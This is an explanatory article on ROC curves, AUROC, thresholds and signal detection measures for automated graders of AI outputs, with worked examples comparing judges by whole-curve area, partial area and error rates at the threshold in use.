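# ROC curves and thresholds for automated graders: trading strictness against leniency

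## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

An automated grader, or judge, classifies an AI system's output as acceptable or unacceptable without human review. The output may be an answer to a question, a computer program or the full record of a long task. The judge may be a language model with grading instructions, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a suite of tests a program must pass. Developers rely on judges because AI systems produce far more outputs than people can read.

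Most judges first produce a score, such as a rating from 1 to 5, a probability, or the share of tests that a program passes. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. Outputs that score at or above the threshold pass, and the rest fail. Raising the threshold makes the judge stricter, so fewer bad outputs pass, but fewer good ones do too. Lowering it makes the judge more lenient. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good outputs that pass against the share of bad outputs that pass, across all thresholds. The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number.

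Verdicts need checking because judges make mistakes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a paper on language models that decline to answer when unsure, used the model gpt-oss-20b as its judge and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. The two agreed 91.0% of the time. Larger commercial models did only slightly better, with 92.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 94.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agreement figure also leaves out the direction of the errors. A judge that wrongly fails nine good answers in a hundred and a judge that wrongly passes nine bad ones both score 91%, and they do very different damage. (In this case the errors leaned towards strictness.)

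Any such check needs reference labels, which are verdicts from people or another trusted source. An output is acceptable if its reference label is a pass. Writing about medical tests in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) warn that wrong labels make a test look less accurate than it is. They also warn that a test looks better if its own result influenced the label, because the test is then partly compared with itself. An annotator who sees the judge's verdict before giving an opinion introduces this second bias.

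### The four outcomes

Suppose a judge scores 200 outputs from 1 to 5, and the reference labels mark 100 as acceptable and 100 as unacceptable. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Acceptable outputs | Unacceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The judge tends to score good outputs high and bad ones low, with a lot of overlap in the middle. With a threshold of 4, scores of 4 and 5 pass, and each output falls into one of four cells.

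| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Unacceptable | 20 (false positives) | 80 (true negatives) | 100 |

"Positive" means acceptable here, and a positive verdict is a pass. All the usual rates come out of this table:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes, 70/100 = 0.70. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine learning researchers often call it recall.
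- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge passes, 20/100 = 0.20.
- The true negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge rejects, 80/100 = 0.80. It always equals 1 minus the FPR.
- The base rate is the share of acceptable outputs among all those graded, 100/200 = 0.50.
- Precision is the share of passed outputs that are acceptable, 70/90 = 0.78.

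TPR, FPR and TNR are each calculated from a single row. Doubling the number of unacceptable outputs would not change the TPR, and it would not change the FPR either if the new outputs resembled the old ones. Precision is calculated from a column, which includes both rows, so it changes with the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable outputs.

### Drawing the curve

Threshold 4 was an arbitrary choice. Counting again at each of the others gives a pair of rates for each.

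| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Share of all 200 verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67.5% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The ROC curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left corner, (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nothing passes. It climbs steeply to (0.05, 0.40), then flattens gradually through (0.20, 0.70), (0.40, 0.85) and (0.65, 0.95) to the top right corner, (1, 1), where everything passes. The judge's operating point is the pair for the threshold in use.

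A judge whose scores are unrelated to quality passes good and bad outputs at equal rates at every threshold, so its ROC curve is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect judge's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top.

The first stretch of the curve has a slope of 8, because it adds 40 acceptable outputs and 5 unacceptable ones. Moving the threshold from 5 to 4 adds 30 acceptable outputs and 15 unacceptable ones, a slope of 2. Moving it from 4 to 3 adds 15 acceptable outputs and 20 unacceptable ones, a slope of 0.75, and the last two slopes are 0.4 and about 0.14. Swets and colleagues measure a decision-maker's strictness by the slope at the operating point. They report that in practice it ranges from about 5 for a fairly strict threshold to about 1/5 for a fairly lenient one. Whether to lower the threshold further depends on how serious each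 kind of error is.

Straight lines join the points because the judge can achieve the rates between them by deciding some outputs at random. If it passes every output that scores 5 and flips a coin for each one that scores 4, it averages an FPR of 0.125 and a TPR of 0.55, halfway along the second segment. No single threshold gives these rates, because the scale has no score between 4 and 5.

Real judges can have much longer gaps of this sort. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) plots curves for four language-model judges over 517 attempts at coding work. The best, a DeepSeek model, reaches a TPR near 0.8 while its FPR is still below 0.05. Gemini's curve begins with a straight line from (0, 0) to about (0.2, 0.7), because Gemini gave 181 attempts the same top score of 1.00. No threshold could make Gemini stricter than that without failing every attempt.

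### The area under the curve

AUROC is the area below the curve, on a square whose sides have length 1. The diagonal gives 0.5 and the perfect judge gives 1. For the running example, cut the area into five vertical strips, one for each score. Each strip is a trapezoid, so its area is its width times the average of its two heights:

| Strip (score) | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
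| 5 | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.01000 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.08250 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.775 | 0.15500 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.900 | 0.22500 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.975 | 0.34125 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.81375 |

So AUROC is 0.814. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output has a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with a tie counted as half.

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The 40 acceptable outputs that score 5 each outscore 95 unacceptable ones, which makes 3,800 wins. The 30 that score 4 each outscore 80, which adds 2,400, and those that score 3 and 2 add 900 and 350. Those that score 1 add none, so there are 7,450 wins. There are also 200 + 450 + 300 + 250 + 175 = 1,375 ties, each counted as half a win, which adds 687.5. The total is 8,137.5 out of 10,000, or 0.81375 again.

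The two values match because each strip counts the wins and half the ties for one group of unacceptable outputs, so the strips together cover all the pairs. For example, the strip for score 3 has a width of 0.20, which is the share of unacceptable outputs that score 3. Its average height is 0.775, which is the share of acceptable outputs that score higher (0.70) plus half the share that score the same (0.075).

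Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made this equivalence familiar to radiologists with a table of the same form. One reader had rated 109 brain scans from 1, "definitely normal", to 5, "definitely abnormal"; 58 of the patients were in fact normal and 51 were not. Trapezoids and pair counting both gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. Coarse scales tend to understate the area slightly because they lump together cases that a finer scale would have ranked. Hanley and McNeil credit the psychologists David Green and John Swets with the proof that the area equals the chance of ranking a pair correctly. The proof assumes no particular distribution of scores, only that higher scores mean more suspicion (or, for a judge, more approval).

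AUROC therefore measures only ranking. Scoring every output ten points too high would not change a judge's AUROC.

### What the threshold changes

Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the ROC curve but leaves the scores unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.814. The share of correct verdicts, however, ranges from 65% at threshold 2 to 75% at threshold 4. Someone who saw only those two percentages would probably think they came from two judges of different quality, even though the same judge produced both.

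In memory experiments, two people with equally good memories can differ in accuracy because one is more willing to say "old". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives an example in which two people try to tell faces they have seen before from new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The second has rates of 98% and 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet their memories may be equally good. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, assumes that old and new faces each produce a bell-shaped spread of familiarity and that a person says "old" above some cut. The distance between the centres of the two spreads, in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the cut, measured from the midpoint between the centres, is the criterion c. Both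 people have a d′ of about 2.0, but the second puts the cut one standard deviation lower.

That conclusion depends on the assumed bell shapes. Without them, two operating points are not enough to tell whether two judges differ in skill or only in strictness. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography, in which one threshold catches 80% of cancers with 20% false alarms and a more lenient one catches 95% with 50%. These points may or may not lie on the same curve, and you need the curve to find out. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies the argument to language-model judges, describing two judges compared at their default settings as "two arbitrary points on two different curves".

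Some judges report only pass or fail. If the judge in the running example reported only its verdicts at threshold 4, an outsider could plot one point, (0.20, 0.70), and join it to the two corners. The area under those two lines is 0.07 + 0.68 = 0.75. This area always equals (TPR + TNR) / 2, here (0.70 + 0.80) / 2, which is called balanced accuracy. (It is also a rescaling of Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR.) The judge's ranking is unchanged, but the outsider cannot see how it ranks outputs within the passes or within the fails, so all of those pairs count as ties. With verdicts at threshold 5, the same judge would get 0.675. An "AUROC" computed from pass/fail verdicts therefore describes only one threshold, and comparing it with an AUROC computed from scores is unfair.

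### What the base rate changes

The 200 outputs were half good and half bad. Real streams of outputs seldom are, and precision is very sensitive to the mix. Write b for the base rate:

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

With the threshold still at 4, the judge's precision depends on the share of outputs that are acceptable. If a strong system produces 1,000 outputs and 900 are acceptable, the judge passes 630 of those and 20 of the 100 unacceptable ones, so precision is 630/650 = 0.97. If a weak system produces 1,000 outputs and only 100 are acceptable, the judge passes 70 of those and 180 of the 900 unacceptable ones, so precision falls to 70/250 = 0.28. Nearly three in four passes are then wrong, although the judge still passes 70% of acceptable outputs and 20% of unacceptable ones.

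A stricter threshold helps somewhat here. At threshold 5, the judge passes 40 good outputs and 45 bad ones, which raises precision to 0.47 but rejects most of the good outputs.

Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, gives the milder example of a jungle guide who identifies poisonous frogs with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Her warnings are right 83% of the time when half the frogs are poisonous, but 61% of the time when a quarter are.

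The raw pass rate is also misleading. In the two streams above, the judge passes 65% and 25% of outputs, while the true shares of good outputs are 90% and 10%. The strong system therefore looks weaker than it is, and the weak one looks stronger. These calculations assume that TPR and FPR stay fixed as the mix changes. That assumption is worth checking, since a system that fails more often may also fail in new ways.

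### Which class is "positive"

Many papers treat failure as the positive class, as doctors do with disease. Under that convention, the example judge has a TPR of 0.80 (bad outputs caught) and an FPR of 0.30 (good outputs wrongly flagged) at threshold 4. When acceptable outputs are the positive class instead, the TPR is 1 minus the paper's FPR, and the FPR is 1 minus the paper's TPR. AUROC stays the same as long as the scores are reversed too, because the same pairs of good and bad outputs are still ranked correctly.

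*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) shows why the choice of positive class matters. Its agent checks texts against Canadian and Quebec law, and the positive class is non-conforming texts. The agent classified all fifteen test texts correctly, ten non-conforming and five conforming. The paper gives uncertainty intervals of 0.72 to 1.00 for recall and 0.57 to 1.00 for specificity. Specificity here is the share of conforming texts that pass, so it rests on only five texts and could be as low as 0.57. A reader who takes recall to mean the share of good texts that pass would use the wrong interval.

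Sometimes the reader has to infer which class counts as positive. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's TPR and FPR from a small labelled set and uses them to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's reported failure rate. It calls the labels correctness labels, but the formula only makes sense if a positive is a failure. In other work, neither class is a failure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses pairs of chatbot answers and treats a case as positive if people preferred the answer from Alpaca-13B. Sensitivity is then the judge's rate of agreement with people when they preferred Alpaca's answer, and specificity is its rate of agreement when they preferred the other answer.

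### Origins

The name "receiver operating characteristic" comes from radar, where it described how well an operator and the equipment could tell whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft. *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays* dates the first curves to the Second World War, but Krupinski dates the method to the early 1950s. The mathematical theory is from the 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the behaviour of ideal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green turned the results into a theory of how people detect faint sounds and other weak stimuli. In medicine, radiologists tried after the war to find out which of four imaging techniques was best for tuberculosis screening, but readers disagreed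 so much, with each other and with themselves, that nobody could tell. Lee Lusted brought ROC analysis to the field in the 1960s, and over the next two decades it became the standard way to assess diagnostic tests. Machine learning researchers mostly compared classifiers by their share of right answers until 1997, when Bradley recommended using the area under the curve instead, arguing that it depends on neither the threshold nor the mix of classes.

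## The case for comparing judges by the whole curve

A developer choosing a judge usually has several candidates, each with a default threshold that somebody picked for another purpose or that follows from the wording of its prompt. The first of three main views on how to choose is that the developer should ignore these defaults, pick the judge with the best ROC curve, and set the threshold afterwards. The developer can change a judge's strictness in a minute by moving the threshold, but improving how well its scores separate good outputs from bad ones takes a better model, better instructions or more training.

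On this view, ranking judges by accuracy at their default settings can be badly misleading. An excellent judge with a misplaced threshold may rank below a mediocre one whose threshold happens to suit the test, even though the excellent judge's threshold is very easy to correct.

### Measuring skill and strictness separately

In signal detection theory, d′ measures the skill and c the strictness, and both can be calculated from a judge's TPR and FPR. Let the bell curve for unacceptable outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let the one for acceptable outputs have the same width and mean d′, and call the threshold t. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z for the inverse, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

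FPR = Φ(−t), so z(FPR) = −t

TPR = Φ(d′ − t), so z(TPR) = d′ − t

Subtracting the first z from the second removes the threshold. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint, d′/2:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2 = t − d′/2

A positive c means the judge is strict, and a negative c means it is lenient. The score difference between a random acceptable output and a random unacceptable one has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

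For the judge in the running example, the formulas give:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.29 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.26 | −1.02 |

Strictness changes by almost two standard deviations from top to bottom, while d′ barely changes. The theory is especially useful for judges that report only pass or fail. From the single point at threshold 4, it predicts an AUROC of Φ(1.37/√2) = 0.83, much closer to the full curve's 0.814 than the 0.75 we got from straight lines. This estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption, which we cannot test with a single point.

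*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the criterion c also has no fixed zero. It measures the threshold from the midpoint between the average scores of the acceptable and unacceptable outputs in the test. If the unacceptable outputs in a new test score one standard deviation lower, the midpoint drops by half a standard deviation and c rises by 0.5, even though the threshold hasn't moved. Values of c are therefore hard to compare unless the judges graded the same outputs.

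### Evidence from language models

Language models seem to differ in strictness separately from skill. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a budget. Some recommendations came with an account, more or less detailed, of the checks the recommending model had supposedly made. The evidence stayed the same throughout. The paper treats a rejection as the positive verdict, but the rates and the sign of c are converted here so that a pass is positive. With no account attached, the judges passed 61% of correct recommendations and about 1% of flawed ones. With a detailed account, they passed 40% of correct recommendations and no flawed ones. The detailed account made the judges stricter without reducing their skill: c rose from 0.94 to 1.59, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Accuracy fell from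 0.80 to 0.70 because the judges rejected more correct recommendations.

Chen and colleagues conclude that poor discrimination calls for a more capable model, while a misplaced criterion calls for recalibration. But their evidence that d′ held steady is weaker than it appears from the figures. The judges caught nearly every flaw, so their FPR was close to zero, where z(FPR) approaches minus infinity. The researchers therefore had to apply a standard correction to extreme rates, and d′ depends heavily on that correction when the FPR is this low. It is safe to conclude only that the judges did not get worse at catching flaws.

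The first view assumes that a judge's scores carry enough information to set the threshold later, and one of the five also shows that this assumption can fail. The Qwen model's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. No threshold on that rating would separate its mistaken rejections from its sound decisions.

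Dong and colleagues studied a related decision: whether a model should act at all, for example by calling a software tool. On one benchmark, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models need opposite corrections, which a reader could not tell from their nearly identical scores.

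The researchers then moved the criterion directly by adding a fixed direction to the internal activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%, and c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. They also trained four models to imitate their own steered versions, which shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the right answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Across the study's 44 models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. Strictness showed no such trend, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model were on opposite sides of neutral. These results fit the idea that skill is a capability, while strictness is a setting. But deciding whether to act is a different task from grading, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

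### Strict and lenient human raters

Examination boards have the same problem with human markers. An essay marker can be harsh or generous, and also good or bad at telling strong essays from weak ones. DeCarlo (2008), in *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring*, applied signal detection theory to several scoring databases from ETS, the American testing organisation.

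Park (2011) explains the model in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, a thesis that DeCarlo supervised. In the model, every essay belongs to one of several hidden quality classes, one for each score in the marking guide. The parameter d measures how well a rater tells the classes apart. The rater's criteria are the cutoffs between one score and the next, and they reflect severity. The model estimates d and the criteria from the pattern of scores that different raters gave, so nobody needs to know the correct score of any essay.

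Raters' severity is unstable. Park cites studies in which it changed between grading periods, and one in which trained raters' severity differed from day to day over seven days of marking. In Park's simulations, such changes had only a minimal effect on how accurately the model sorted essays into their true classes. Changes in the raters' discrimination had a greater effect.

That supports the first view well, provided that severity is corrected for. The model estimates each rater's severity and adjusts for it before classifying an essay. If a board used the raw scores instead, candidates who sat the test in a month when raters were harsh would get lower marks. A developer who installs a judge at its default threshold is likewise making no correction for the judge's severity.

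### Comparing judges at a matched rate

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the 2026 paper that calls default settings arbitrary points on different curves, turns the idea into a formal argument, using different axes from the ROC curve. The judges assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers edit the claims, either preserving the meaning, for example by reordering clauses, or changing it, for example by replacing "some" with "all" or deleting a "may". Invariance, S, is the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

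S and R compare a judge's verdict on a claim with its verdict on an edited version, regardless of which verdict was right, so neither is a TPR or an FPR. A judge that got every pass/fail verdict backwards would score 1 on both, with a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 1. But the trade-off is similar. A judge that reacts more readily to edits catches more of the important ones and also reacts to more of the trivial ones, so R is analogous to TPR and 1 − S to FPR. Varying the threshold traces out a curve, which the paper calls a frontier.

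Its Proposition 3 states that the judge with the higher reported sensitivity can be the worse instrument at every setting. The proof constructs two judges:

- Judge A has R = 1 − S at every threshold. It changes its verdict equally often whether or not the edit mattered, so it is guessing.
- Judge B does slightly better throughout. At any given R, its S is higher by a small amount, say 0.05.

Suppose A's threshold is set so that it reacts to almost everything, and B's so that it reacts to very little. A has sensitivity R = 0.9 and invariance S = 0.1, while B has R = 0.1 and S = 0.95. Someone who compares only the sensitivities will conclude that A is nine times as good. But if B's threshold were changed so that its R was also 0.9, its S would be 0.15 to A's 0.1, and B would be better.

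The proposition is correct, but it refutes only a fairly weak position, that judges can be compared on one rate alone. It shows that one rate can mislead, but not how often this happens with real judges. Anyone who saw both rates would notice that R + S is 1.00 for A and 1.05 for B, and would not be misled. The curves are needed when one judge is better on the first rate and the other on the second, as in Swets and colleagues' mammography example.

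The remedy is to fix one coordinate and compare the other. For ordinary graders, that means setting every candidate to the same FPR, such as 5%, and seeing which passes the most good outputs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* collected grades from seven language models, applied its own thresholds to get S to at least 0.90, and then compared R. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

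Even this matching is approximate. The seven judges' values of S ranged from 0.906 to 0.979, because a model that gives only a few distinct grades has only a few possible thresholds. GLM-4.7-Flash had two usable thresholds, and its R was 0.168 at an S of 0.979. DeepSeek V4 Flash had an R of 0.245 at an S of 0.906. DeepSeek may be the more sensitive judge, or its threshold may just make it react more readily. The method was meant to distinguish between these two explanations.

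### Curves that cross

If one judge's curve lies above another's everywhere, that judge is better at any strictness, and the threshold can be set later. If the curves cross, neither is best overall, and the better judge depends on how strict the grading needs to be.

The simple version of signal detection theory rules this out. With two bell curves of equal width, z(TPR) = d′ + z(FPR), which is a straight line with a slope of 1. Two judges give two parallel lines, and the one with the higher d′ is ahead at every FPR. If the widths differ, the slope changes:

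z(TPR) = a + s × z(FPR)

Here s is the standard deviation of the unacceptable outputs' scores divided by that of the acceptable outputs' scores, and a is the height of the line where the FPR is 0.5. When s is below 1, the acceptable outputs' scores are more spread out. A few acceptable outputs score far above all the unacceptable ones, so the ROC curve rises steeply at the strict end. Others score far lower, so the curve approaches the top slowly. Two lines with different slopes always meet, so if two judges' lines have different slopes, their ROC curves always cross.

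The ordinary d′ then drifts with the threshold. In the running example it slips from 1.39 to 1.26, because the slope is about 0.93. A corrected measure allows for the slope:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(TPR) − s × z(FPR))

With s = 0.93, d_a stays between 1.32 and 1.35 at all four thresholds. AUROC is Φ(d_a/√2).

Slopes well below 1 are common in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on trivia questions. The score was the probability that a model gave to its own answer, and right answers were the positive class. At the standard temperature setting, the slopes were 0.63 and 0.57 for the two instruction-tuned models and 0.78 for the one without that tuning. Human recognition memory typically has a slope of about 0.80.

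A slope that low can change which judge is better at a given FPR. Suppose two invented judges both have d_a = 1.35, and so an AUROC of 0.83, but one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0.6. At an FPR of 1%, the first passes 16% of good outputs and the second passes 39%. At an FPR of 50%, the first passes 91% and the second 87%.

Cacioli's figures also show how poorly bell-curve measures can match the data. Mistral has a higher d_a than Llama (1.97 against 1.39), and Cacioli calls it the more capable discriminator, but its AUROC is lower (0.713 against 0.773). If the bell-curve model fitted, both measures would rank the two models in the same order. Cacioli advises caution about Mistral's d_a because it depends heavily on how the scores are grouped. An AUROC from counted pairs is therefore safer for comparing judges.

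But no version of AUROC can settle a comparison between judges whose curves cross. Suppose one judge's curve runs vertically from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then in a straight line to (1, 1). Another's runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then horizontally to (1, 1). Both judges have an AUROC of 0.75.

The first judge recognises half of the good outputs with certainty and cannot tell the other half from the bad ones. It can pass 50% of good outputs without a single false pass, but to pass all of them it must pass everything. The second recognises half of the bad outputs with certainty and cannot tell the rest from the good ones. It can pass every good output while rejecting half of the bad, but no threshold lets it pass good outputs without also passing some bad ones. A developer who wants to release passed outputs unchecked needs the first judge, while one who only wants to reduce the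 number of outputs people read needs the second. For goals between these two, combining the judges may work better than using either alone. If each output is sent to one of the two judges at random with equal probability, with the first set at an (FPR, TPR) of (0, 0.5) and the second at (0.5, 1), the combination has an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.75. At that FPR, the first judge alone has a TPR of 0.625 and the second 0.5.

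### Partial AUROC

Defenders of the whole-curve view can reply that the area can be measured over only the part of the curve that matters, a method medical researchers worked out in the late 1980s. This partial AUROC is usually the area between two values of FPR. Dividing it by the width of that FPR range gives the average TPR within the range, which is easier to interpret.

For FPRs from 0 to 0.2, the first of the two crossing judges has a partial area of 0.11, an average TPR of 0.55. The second has 0.04, an average of 0.20. The judge in the running example has 0.0925, an average of 0.46. So the running example's judge, with the highest AUROC of the three at 0.814, comes second when false passes have to be rare. (The full area also counts thresholds that nobody would use.)

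A developer who must avoid losing good outputs can restrict the TPR instead. Averaged over TPRs of 0.9 and above, the first crossing judge rejects 10% of bad outputs and the second rejects 52.5%. A third version sets both a maximum FPR and a minimum TPR, and measures the area under the curve within the remaining rectangle.

The weakness is that somebody has to choose the band, and a small change to it can reverse the result. Between FPRs of 0.2 and 0.4, the first crossing judge has the higher average TPR, 0.65 against 0.60. If the band moves up by 0.1, to between 0.3 and 0.5, the second judge leads by 0.80 to 0.70. The right band depends on how many bad outputs the developer can tolerate, which can't be read from the curves.

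Using partial AUROC therefore means giving up much of the original claim. The developer can no longer choose a judge before considering strictness, because the choice now depends on roughly how strict the judge will have to be. The developer can still set the exact threshold later, and default thresholds are still a poor basis for comparison. But the more precisely the developer knows the tolerable FPR, the narrower the band should be, and if it narrows to a single FPR, the developer is only comparing the judges' TPRs at that point.

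## The case for error rates at the threshold in use

In many uses of a judge, only one point on the ROC curve matters. For example, a developer grades a few thousand outputs from each of two systems and reports that the new system passes 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Every verdict came from the same threshold, so the judge's behaviour at other thresholds had no effect on the result. The second main view therefore treats the judge as a measuring instrument and rates it by its TPR and FPR at the threshold the developer uses. On this view, AUROC is the wrong summary because it also reflects performance at thresholds the developer doesn't use.

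### How a judge shrinks differences

Suppose a share x of a system's outputs is acceptable. The judge passes a share TPR of these, and it also passes a share FPR of the remaining 1 − x:

measured pass rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × x

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on a second system, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the constant FPR:

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

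The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J. William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, though Charles Peirce had published the same measure in 1884. J is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality and 1 for a perfect judge. On the ROC plot, J is the height of the operating point above the diagonal.

Take two systems whose true pass rates are 60% and 80%, and grade both with the judge from the running example:

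| Threshold | J | Measured rate, 60% system | Measured rate, 80% system | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 26% | 33% | 7 points |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 0.45 | 67% | 76% | 9 points |
| 2 | 0.30 | 83% | 89% | 6 points |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The judge's AUROC is 0.814 in every row. At threshold 2 both systems look very good, and the 20-point gap between them has shrunk to 6 points. Lowering the threshold raises J as long as the ROC curve's slope is above 1, because each step then adds a larger share of the acceptable outputs than of the unacceptable ones. The slope is 2 for the step down to threshold 4 and 0.75 for the step down to threshold 3, so J peaks at threshold 4.

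### J against accuracy and F1

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, build on this formula to argue that developers should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges identically and is easier to read. The researchers, most of them at Meta, want a measure that stays the same when the mix of good and bad outputs in the labelled set changes, and when somebody swaps the positive and negative classes. Both requirements matter because labelled sets for safety work usually contain few violations, which are rare and expensive to find.

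Accuracy fails the first requirement because it depends on the mix of violations and acceptable outputs. If 5% of outputs are violations, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fails both requirements because precision depends on the mix and F1 ignores true negatives. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, also depends on the mix. J meets both requirements. Each of its two rates is calculated from a single class, and their difference stays the same if we swap which class counts as positive. J needs only pass/fail verdicts, so it works for human reviewers as well as language models.

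The paper's first example is a set of 1,000 outputs, 83 of which break a rule. It treats violations as positive, but the TPR and FPR here follow the usual convention, with acceptable outputs as positive.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outputs passed (TPR) | 784 of 917 (0.85) | 848 of 917 (0.92) |
| Violations passed (FPR) | 20 of 83 (0.24) | 36 of 83 (0.43) |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
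| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 for catching violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on both accuracy and F1, though it lets through almost twice as many violations. Its accuracy is higher because the set has eleven acceptable outputs for every violation, and B makes fewer errors on the acceptable ones. A judge that passed everything would have a higher accuracy than either, at 0.92, but a J of 0. B's lead on both metrics comes entirely from the proportion of violations in the set. The paper does not make the calculation, but if half the outputs were violations and the two judges kept their error rates, A would lead on accuracy by 0.81 to 0.75 and on F1 by 0.80 to 0.69.

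Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges with random TPRs and FPRs, and five AI systems with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose measured rates put the most pairs of systems in the right order. The researchers then tested how often they could identify that judge using different measures calculated on a separate labelled set. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. When the selection was wrong, the average loss in ranking accuracy was also smaller with balanced accuracy, at 3.3 points against 6.7 with accuracy.

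The order of the four measures is believable, but the size of the gaps depends on an odd population of judges. The simulation draws TPR and FPR independently between 0 and 1, so half the judges are worse than a coin flip. Nobody would shortlist those judges, so we can learn little from the figures about choosing between three decent candidates.

### When the judge with the lower J is better

Balanced accuracy failed to pick the best judge in a quarter of the scenarios. Some of those failures are due to chance in the samples, but J also does not account for noise in the measured pass rate. The arithmetic that follows is not from Collot and colleagues.

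Each verdict is either a pass or a fail, so if the measured pass rate is y, a single verdict has a standard deviation of √(y(1 − y)). The measured difference between two systems is on average J times their true difference, and its noise is proportional to that standard deviation. For a fixed number of graded outputs, the judge with the highest J/√(y(1 − y)) therefore separates the systems best.

Suppose about 5% of outputs are acceptable, as with attempts at very hard problems. A strict judge with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0 has a J of 0.5. A lenient judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has a J of 0.6, so it scores higher on balanced accuracy. But the strict judge passes 2.5% of outputs, so its verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.16, and the ratio of J to standard deviation is 3.2. The lenient judge passes 33% of outputs, most of them unacceptable, so its standard deviation is 0.47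 and its ratio is 1.3. The strict judge needs about 1,950 outputs from each system to distinguish a true rate of 4% from one of 6% with a measured gap of two standard errors, and the lenient judge needs about 12,300.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the Fisher information in a single verdict, which measures how much we can learn about the true pass rate from that verdict. When the error rates are known, it equals J²/(y(1 − y)), the square of the ratio above.

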